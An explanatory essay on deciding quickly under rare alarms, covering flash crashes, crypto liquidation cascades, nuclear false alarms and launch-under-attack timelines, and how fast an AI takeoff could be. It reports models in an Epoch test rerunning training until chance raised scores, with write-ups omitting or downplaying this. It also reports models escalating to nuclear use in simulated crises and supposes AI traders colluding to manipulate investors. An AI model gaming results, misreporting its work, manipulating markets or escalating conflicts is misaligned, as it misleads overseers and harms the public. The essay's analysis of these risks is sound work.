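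Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. Screeners then find something regularly and learn when they have missed one. This works because everyone knows what a gun looks like. If an event has no precedent, the designers of a drill have to guess what its signs will be, and staff may learn to recognise the wrong ones.

An intelligent adversary is harder to respond to than a natural disaster such as a flood, because it can learn what the response will be and plan around it. In 1973 Egypt held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that Israeli intelligence read the preparations for a real attack as another exercise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that somebody trying to kill everyone could anticipate the survivors' plans, and they include machine intelligence among the possible adversaries.

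An adversary can exploit a quick, predictable response. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on investors who reliably buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall. AI traders able to predict this behavior could coordinate to manipulate these investors. Similarly, anyone who can fake the signal that triggers an automatic shutdown can shut the system down.

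### Could machines react instead?

The natural solution to most of these problems is to automate the response. A computer can compare sensor readings and issue a command in milliseconds, and it does not panic or get bored when nothing happens. If there are only a few seconds to act, automation may be the only way to respond in time, as with the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

But automation does not make an alarm more likely to be real. A computer with the same data as a person should calculate the same probability, only sooner. Suppose designers automate the response in the earlier example and require one further check. The system will respond to a false alarm about once a century and to a real attack about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 100 mistakes for each justified response. It will also check only for what its designers specified, whereas a person might notice something odd that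 they had not thought of, such as an attack far too small to make sense.

If two rivals each have such a system, there will be a mistaken response about every 50 years instead of every 100. The other rival's system will then be responding to a real attack, so its checks won't catch the original error.

### What happened in fast markets

Financial markets provide the best evidence on how fast automated systems interact, because exchanges record every trade. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the trouble began at 2:32 p.m., when an investment fund started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program had a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As other traders' programs bought and resold the contracts, trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.

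Within 13 minutes the price of the contracts fell 5.1%. Buy orders dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. The fall in share prices briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded from trading records that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders quickly took the last contracts available at each price, which pushed the price further before slower traders could react. This did not require any program to malfunction. The fund's program followed its instructions and, as far as anyone knows, so did the others.

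Automation also stopped the fall in the contracts, when a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in them for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which kept falling as automatic sell orders met almost no buyers. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by an orderly reopening.

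Smaller crashes happen much faster. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson and colleagues, 2012) reports frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds in share prices from 2006 to 2011. It attributes them to a new kind of market in which machines mostly interact with one another. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counts price moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds in 100 heavily traded American shares. There were 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although about a third of the 2021 total came on a single day, mostly in the shares of American Airlines.

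It is less clear that fast machines caused the mini flash crashes. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) found that one large order was the main cause in at least 60% of cases. Henrichs and colleagues blame a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers more than a chain of rapid reactions. If they are right, slowing the machines would not prevent most of these crashes. Nobody could step in during a crash either, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

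The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 is the best case for automation. Many traders had bet with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically sell such a trader's holdings when the losses approach the trader's deposit. Each forced sale lowers the price, which can force more sales. If each dollar of forced selling causes *λ* dollars more, an initial amount *V* grows to

*total forced selling = V / (1 − λ)*

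If *λ* were 0.9, one dollar of selling would become ten. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, found that it was only about 0.1 to 0.2 on one exchange, Hyperliquid, so a dollar became at most about $1.25. One reason was that an automatic backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling instead of passing it on to the open market. Even so, 88% of the selling happened within half an hour. Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), compared seven such crashes and found no single early-warning signal that worked for all of them.

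The same exchange's last line of defence was cruder. When losing traders could not cover their debts, the exchange automatically closed winning traders' positions to make up the shortfall. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, reports that it closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes and took more than it needed. He estimates that winning traders unnecessarily lost between $45 million and $51.7 million in profits. Acting quickly typically causes losses like these. The exchange stayed solvent, but it had little time for a slower calculation that could have been fairer.

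People in these markets can repay money and sometimes cancel trades, an advantage that nuclear forces lack. But the markets may become harder to manage as traders hand more decisions to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to supervise everything the agents do.

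### When speed is worth buying

Speed is clearly worthwhile when it makes the lag shorter than the window and a false alarm does little harm. It can also be worthwhile when false alarms do great harm, if people use the time saved for checking. If better sensors detect an attack ten minutes earlier, the officers can decide ten minutes earlier or use the time to get another independent report. In the table, one more check can raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 49%, while deciding faster doesn't change that chance.

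Another good use of speed is to take a small, reversible step that gives more time to respond. The five-second trading pause in 2010 did not require anyone to know why prices were falling. It gave buyers a chance to return, and would have done almost no harm if it had been a mistake. Such a step has a low *F*, so the rule allows it on weak evidence, but requires better evidence for drastic action.

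Some fire-suppression systems in computer rooms already work this way. They flood the room with gas, which is expensive to replace, and some types can kill anyone inside. When one smoke detector trips, the system sounds an alarm so that people can leave and somebody can investigate. It releases the gas only if a second detector trips.

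## What does the nuclear record show about deciding in minutes?

American satellites raise the alarm when they detect the heat of a rocket engine, but officers normally want ground radar to detect the missiles as well before they tell the president that an attack is certain. The radar check takes several minutes, and a missile from Russia takes only about 30 minutes to arrive.

### The half hour

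In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) drew up a timetable for an American launch under attack. The times in the first four rows are in minutes from the enemy's launch.

| Step | Missile from a Soviet silo | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report reaches the command posts | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Radar confirms the report | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
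| Last moment to order a launch | 24 to 27 | 6 to 9 |
| Warheads land | 30 | 12 |
| Minutes left for the president to decide | 13.5 to 20.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

Several conference calls take place between the satellite report and the president's decision. First, duty officers at the command posts discuss whether the report is real. If it looks threatening, the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, calls a *threat assessment conference*. Only the last call, the *missile attack conference*, includes the president. Marsh allowed about a minute for each call in her fastest case. If the president orders a launch, missile crews have to decode the order, check that it is genuine and launch, which takes at least three minutes. Marsh thought six minutes was more realistic, because nobody has ever received such an order outside an exercise.

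Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide, even against missiles from Russia. Marsh's figures probably allow too much time. She expected radar to confirm the attack within ten minutes, but the radars of the early 1960s gave only about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), so radars like those would confirm an attack about halfway through the flight. A one-minute briefing also seems short. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD and watched many exercises, writes in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) that aides must reach the president and verify his identity. Officers must explain the options, the likely deaths and the fallout over neighbouring countries, and the president may want to consult advisers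 who are hard to find.

If a submarine fires from close to the coast, the president may have no time to decide. The option is therefore least likely to work against the attack that could kill him soonest.

The two-sensor check is still the standard in a US Strategic Command instruction issued in 2011 and released, with redactions, in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, notes that newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction requires "unambiguous" warning of an attack on North America. For shorter-range missiles fired at troops abroad, commanders accept more false warnings in exchange for speed. That fits the rule for acting, since soldiers lose very little by taking shelter needlessly. Hayes worries that both kinds of warning depend on some of the same satellites and ground stations, so an error in one could spread to the other. Staff at one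 American warning base see six to 20 missile launches on a quiet shift, but a war like those in Ukraine or Iran can involve hundreds in a day.

The requirement that a second type of sensor confirm a warning may be weaker in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that both countries require two types of sensor when tension is low but only one when it is high. In a supplement, Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Under that rule, alarming intelligence and a single faulty sensor could together be enough. It is reasonable to take the intelligence into account, but a political crisis is not evidence that a computer is working. Blair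 added that in a crisis NORAD might treat even an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

### Why planners wanted the option

In the 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike with thousands of missiles could destroy the command posts and the Minuteman missiles in their silos. The government adopted launch under attack in 1979, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). If the missiles could launch before incoming warheads landed, an enemy would expect to hit only empty silos and would have less reason to attack.

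That reason has weakened. Falcone and colleagues cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a Russian first strike. Russia would also have emptied many of its own silos, leaving the United States with fewer targets and more warheads for each. The fear of losing the president is harder to answer. Winnefeld writes that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult.

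Winnefeld would keep the land-based missiles, partly as insurance against a technical fault in the submarines' missiles or warheads. He would also keep the option of firing the land-based missiles at once if the president is certain. Defenders can also point out that launch under attack is optional. Falcone and colleagues reply that merely having the option puts pressure on the president, who would face the consequences of indecision if the attack were real.

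### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, missile crews went on high alert, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Attack simulation software that NORAD used to test its computers had got into the live warning display. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

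The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that officers took six minutes to learn that the satellites had not detected any. Finding the cause took much longer. NORAD (1980) described four months of testing and analysis by a board like those that investigate aircraft accidents.

The next year a component in a NORAD computer malfunctioned three times. The computer's routine messages normally reported "000" missiles, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 incoming submarine missiles. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, gives the duration of the error as six seconds on 28 May and about 30 minutes on 3 June. Operators recognised the first error at once. On 3 June, bomber crews started their engines and the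 president's command aircraft taxied into position before commanders saw that the sensors showed nothing unusual and called off the alert. Programmers then modified the software to recognise a repeat. When the error recurred on 6 June, the modified software did not identify it immediately, and some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

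Defense Secretary Harold Brown traced the trouble to a 46-cent chip but told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. He warned that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alarm, but said the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, reported 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. The Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Odom said on 3 June that he had monitored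 the previous night's call and found it "eerie", which supports the June date.

The precautions carried their own risk. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert, starting a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

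### Sunlight in 1983, a research rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the probable cause of this false alarm. The sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana lined up near the equinox, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out natural light, but that night the angle made the reflection much stronger.

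Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked satellite warnings, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

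Petrov removed one bad report from a chain that contained other checks. The satellite's warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, and according to the physicist Pavel Podvig, standard Soviet procedure was to wait for actual nuclear explosions before firing. The common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore goes further than the evidence.

The 1995 case is even more disputed. On 25 January a Norwegian and American team launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar operators. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said the alarm had made him use his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official called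 the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts of the incident. Most say that officers saw within minutes that the rocket was no threat, though one Russian newspaper says it took half an hour. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten. The Kremlin had a reason to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak. Podvig's *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) reports that the Russian military considered the incident proof that the system had worked, because it stopped the alarm in time.

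In a 2001 analysis for the Cato Institute, Geoffrey Forden counted four serious false alarms and found that satellites had reassured leaders in three of them and caused the one in 1983. People ended these alarms by checking a second source, which usually took a few minutes, and a faster decision would not have helped in any of them.

### Thousands of smaller warnings

The Center for Defense Information counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States from 1977 to 1984, and *Let's go No-LOW* repeats the figure. Marsh's NORAD data list 17,796 routine conferences for 1977 to 1983, and adding a typical year for 1984 gives about the same total as the Center's. NORAD recorded every launch it detected, including Soviet tests, so most of these "false indications" were probably real rockets that nobody mistook for an attack.

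The more serious categories are much smaller. Over the same seven years, NORAD held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and the yearly number rose from 43 to 255. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive equipment, more Soviet testing and changes in the criteria for calling a conference. Only six alarms led to a threat assessment conference, all between 1978 and 1980. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes one from October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that reached a missile attack conference, the stage at which the president decides.

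### How likely is a war by mistake?

Marsh estimated how long it would take for two sensors to produce false alarms at the same time. She assumed one false alarm a year. For a launch under attack, a second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first, which leaves three minutes of the half hour for the crews to launch:

*P(second alarm within 27 minutes) ≈ 27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00005*

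There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so such a coincidence should happen about once in 19,467 years. If one sensor were enough and the president launched on the first alarm, the wait could be as short as a year. The second sensor therefore provides nearly all of the estimated safety, assuming that the two fail independently. But the faults of 1979 and 1980 were in computers that handled the sensors' reports, where a single error could in principle produce false alarms that appeared to come from several sensors at once.

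*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) considers a long crisis in which both superpowers are prepared to launch on a single warning. It estimates about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

Barrett and colleagues made the fullest estimate, which covers both countries in calm and in crisis. In simplified form, it multiplies three numbers:

*yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches*

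The average estimate was a 2% chance per year that one country would launch at the other by mistake. The median was 0.9%, and the 90% range was 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowered the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

They took the rate of false alarms from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, and assumed that a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis most likely comes once in 50 years. Their figure for the chance that a leader would launch is close to a guess. For a crisis, they treated every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. For calm times they had one relevant case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, which brought the average down to a third. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, that case no longer counts, and the same method gives 50% for calm times too. This part of the estimate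 rests on so little data that evidence that the 1995 incident was harmless would raise it.

Decades without such a war rule out only the highest estimates. If the yearly risk were 7%, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be less than 3%. If the yearly risk were 2%, that chance would be 36%, so the outcome would be only mildly surprising. RAND found that the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

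### What near misses can prove

The false alarms are good evidence about the early stages of the process. They show that sensors and computers fail in ways their designers did not foresee, that a repair may not work the first time, and that officers send aircraft up before they know whether a warning is real. There may have been more incidents than we know of, because governments kept some secret for decades, including false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis and the one on 28 May 1980.

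The nuclear record contains very little evidence about the last stage, the president's decision whether to launch. No American president has ever had to decide about an alarm that two types of sensor had confirmed, so nobody knows how often one would launch. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy defends the land-based missiles and cites a Senate investigation, Hart and Goldwater's *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980), to dispute the claim that the false warnings nearly led to war. He is right that several checks remained in the American cases, but peacetime helped those checks work. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argues that the same faults could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political confrontation. He also found that officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator to admitting a flaw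 in how they had organised the system.

Both sides can therefore cite a false alarm that officers catch in six minutes, one as proof that the safeguards work and the other as a failure that stayed small by luck. A better test is how many independent checks were left when the alarm ended, and whether they would still have been there in a crisis. By that test the 1979 alarm was serious, because the display was convincing and the response went as far as launching aircraft, but it was still well short of war.

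### Giving the president more time

Winnefeld's proposal, *decide under attack*, would let the president order a retaliation that begins some hours later. Submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed him, the order would stand. This lengthens the time for verification from minutes to hours, and it does so through contingency planning, because commanders would have to prepare and rehearse the delayed order beforehand. Winnefeld compares the four possible cases:

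| | President launches at once | President does not launch | President gives a delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack is real** | Retaliation | Possibly no retaliation | Retaliation, even if the president dies |
| **Alarm is false** | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | President cancels the order |

The main danger is that a false alarm could be followed by a loss of contact, leaving nobody able to cancel the order. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely. Falcone and colleagues support the proposal but point out that an enemy could cause this by making several sensors show a false attack and then disrupting communications. They expect that the delay and the alternative channels would usually give people time to stop the launch. A second weakness is that Winnefeld keeps the option of immediate launch, which a frightened president could still use.

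Taking missiles off high alert, or *de-alerting*, goes further. Crews might store warheads separately or disable the missiles in a way that takes hours or days to reverse. This is prevention, because nobody can launch a disabled missile on a false alarm. The main objection is that a crisis could start a race to re-alert. Each side would worry that the other was secretly readying its missiles, because the side that finished first could strike while the other's were still disabled. Each would have a reason to start early, which would look like preparation for war. Each side would also find it hard to verify that the other's missiles were off alert.

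Podvig proposes lowering the alert level part of the time and in secret. An attacker would never know whether the missiles were ready, so it would have to assume they were, and neither side would gain by racing. But the other country would get no visible reassurance. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effects of this proposal and of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast. The table gives the median yearly risk of a mistaken launch.

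| Measure | One country adopts it | Both countries adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Lower alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Submarines stay far away | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The figures for lower alert follow almost directly from the assumption that a country at lower alert never launches by mistake, so the submarine result is more informative. Moving the submarines back gives their missiles a flight time similar to that of land-based missiles, so the other side has many minutes to respond instead of almost none. The benefit depends on the other side believing that the submarines have moved, but navies dislike revealing where their submarines are.

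Hidden submarines are also a form of prevention, since they make a fast launch less necessary. But they need someone alive to give the order and a working communications link to receive it. They work best combined with a delayed order of the kind Winnefeld proposes.

### Locks, hotlines and reviews

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code from higher up. Such locks guard against theft and rogue officers, but not against a president who believes a false alarm, since he can authorise the release of the codes.

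A hotline shortens the response lag by speeding up verification. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and in 1976 agreed on a system of messages about nuclear incidents. However, a message denying an attack proves little by itself, because an attacker would send the same one. Advance notices are more useful but can get lost, as Norway's did. The two sides can also misunderstand each other's terms. *Let's go No-LOW* points out that Russian experts commonly take "launch under attack" to mean retaliation after warheads have exploded, whereas the Pentagon means a launch before they land.

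Better sensors for the other side would improve verification without relying on anybody's word. The Congressional Budget Office examined ways to give Russia better access to early-warning data so that it would be less likely to launch by mistake. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, RAND later recommended that the United States compensate for gaps in Russia's warning system and encourage Russia to make its forces more survivable. American officials might hesitate to strengthen an adversary's forces, and Russian officers might distrust American data when they needed it most.

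Fail-safe reviews are also a form of prevention. A government asks independent insiders to search its nuclear systems for faults before they cause an accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Lewis's timeline, has promoted such reviews with three partner organisations since 2020. The reviews require no treaty and don't create a race to put weapons back on alert. But if a review is secret, officials can ignore its findings without the public knowing, and Sagan's account of how officials explained the 1980 failures suggests that they might.

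The measures that depend on trust became harder to adopt when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections and data exchanges gave each side experience of checking the other's forces, which a verified de-alerting agreement would need, although the treaty did not regulate alert levels. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. A country can still adopt delayed orders, more distant submarine patrols or fail-safe reviews on its own.

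### AI in warning and launch decisions

In a King's College London study of simulated crises, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that this matters less than it seems, because no leader is likely to let AI make the launch decision. US law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Leaders also tend to trust their own judgement, and democratic leaders would face public anger if they gave up the decision.

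The argument is convincing for a president who is alive and in contact with the armed forces, but weaker for a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes. In the 1980s that fear led the Soviet Union to develop Perimeter, a partly automatic system. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. The designers left the officers a role but automated much of the process because they expected too little time to respond.

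The AI Frontiers article treats weapons that shorten the time to decide as a greater concern. A hypersonic glide weapon launches on a rocket and then manoeuvres towards its target. The article says such weapons could cut the time to decide to under ten minutes. A satellite should still detect the rocket, but ground radar may detect the low-flying glider very late. The president might then have to choose between acting on data from one sensor and losing the chance to launch before impact.

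AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that an AI system could recognise patterns faster than people do and so detect an attack sooner. She worries about false alarms, because there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train such a system on. Developers would have to rely on simulated attacks, and Falcone and colleagues warn that wrong intelligence about an enemy's missiles would carry over into the simulations. A system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one.

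They also expect operators to trust such a system too much. Petrov could compare the warning with what he knew about satellites and American strategy. An operator who sees only the words "attack in progress", without the raw data, has much less to question. Since attacks almost never happen, the system would nearly always be correct in reporting "no attack", and its operators would come to rely on it. But years of those correct reports would be no evidence that its first alarm was true.

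## How fast could an AI takeoff be, and how much warning would it give?

Officers can plan around a missile's half-hour flight, but an AI takeoff has no known length. Forecasters disagree by years about when one might begin and how long it would last, partly because they disagree about how much progress in AI speeds up further progress.

### When progress feeds on itself

The feedback loop starts when AI systems join the research workforce, which they could enlarge enormously. Chan and colleagues start from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day. An AI system generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that systems as good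 as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

A bigger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The outcome depends on the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the workforce. If *r* is above 1, the extra workers more than make up for the harder ideas, and the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is below 1, it comes later and progress fades. In the model that Chan and colleagues use,

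*growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)*

where *A* is software quality, *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers add, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Since *r* is *λ/β*, growth speeds up as *A* rises only if *r* is above 1.

Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. At the current pace the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The table compares this case with two lower values of *r*, keeping *β* the same.

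| *r* | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 3.4 years |
| 0.61 | 4.5, 5.9, 7.7, 10.1 | about 12.5 years |

By the end of the first row, AI is improving more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Software will eventually reach physical limits that end the acceleration, but nobody knows how far away they are.

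### What could slow the loop

The value of *r* is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it, measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding computing power quickly, which may have produced some of the gains credited to better software. If so, the true *r* would be lower than estimated. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

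A shortage of computing power could stop the loop altogether, because researchers need it to run the experiments that test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce a takeoff. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, computing power is much less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

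Training also takes time. In the first row of the table, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, which is shorter than some of today's large training runs. To keep up that pace, a company would have to go on improving a model it had already trained, or train new ones faster.

The last brake is work that AI does badly, such as judging which experiments are worth running. If people must do a fraction *h* of a project at their usual speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, then

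*overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)*

With *h* at 20% and *s* at 10, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it five times as fast. This bottleneck shrinks as AI takes over more of the remaining 20%, and Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes it.

### The evidence of late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done the closest outside study of whether the loop is already speeding up. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was an index combining many benchmarks.

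Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

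The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

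*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Epoch AI, a research group, gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method. It compared their methods with a recent one that human researchers had devised and neither model had seen. Sol's method, which seems to have copied older work, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for the extra time it took. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

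Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Newer models that already knew the human method still fell short of it, so they also had difficulty carrying out a good idea.

METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible because METR studied people and AI working together, and an assistant can speed up a research team without being able to replace it. Epoch's test also covered only one discovery, and developers have since released stronger models. But if people have to check everything an AI reports about its research, the checking still runs at human speed.

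The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

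| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extension of staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but at least two of the methods depend on data from the same company, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

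### The case for a slower course

The November forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much the pace has increased. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, it contributed a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8). If the increase was instead a factor of 1.4, METR's lower figure, the same share gives a factor of only about 1.3.

The group's forecasts have also shifted a lot in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, showed a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That December, the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, three months before METR's report,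 even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the report implied. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong, so another large revision would not be surprising.

Good benchmark scores may also exaggerate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's combined benchmark index. If the judgement these tasks require improves more slowly than coding, the work left to humans will limit how fast the whole loop can run.

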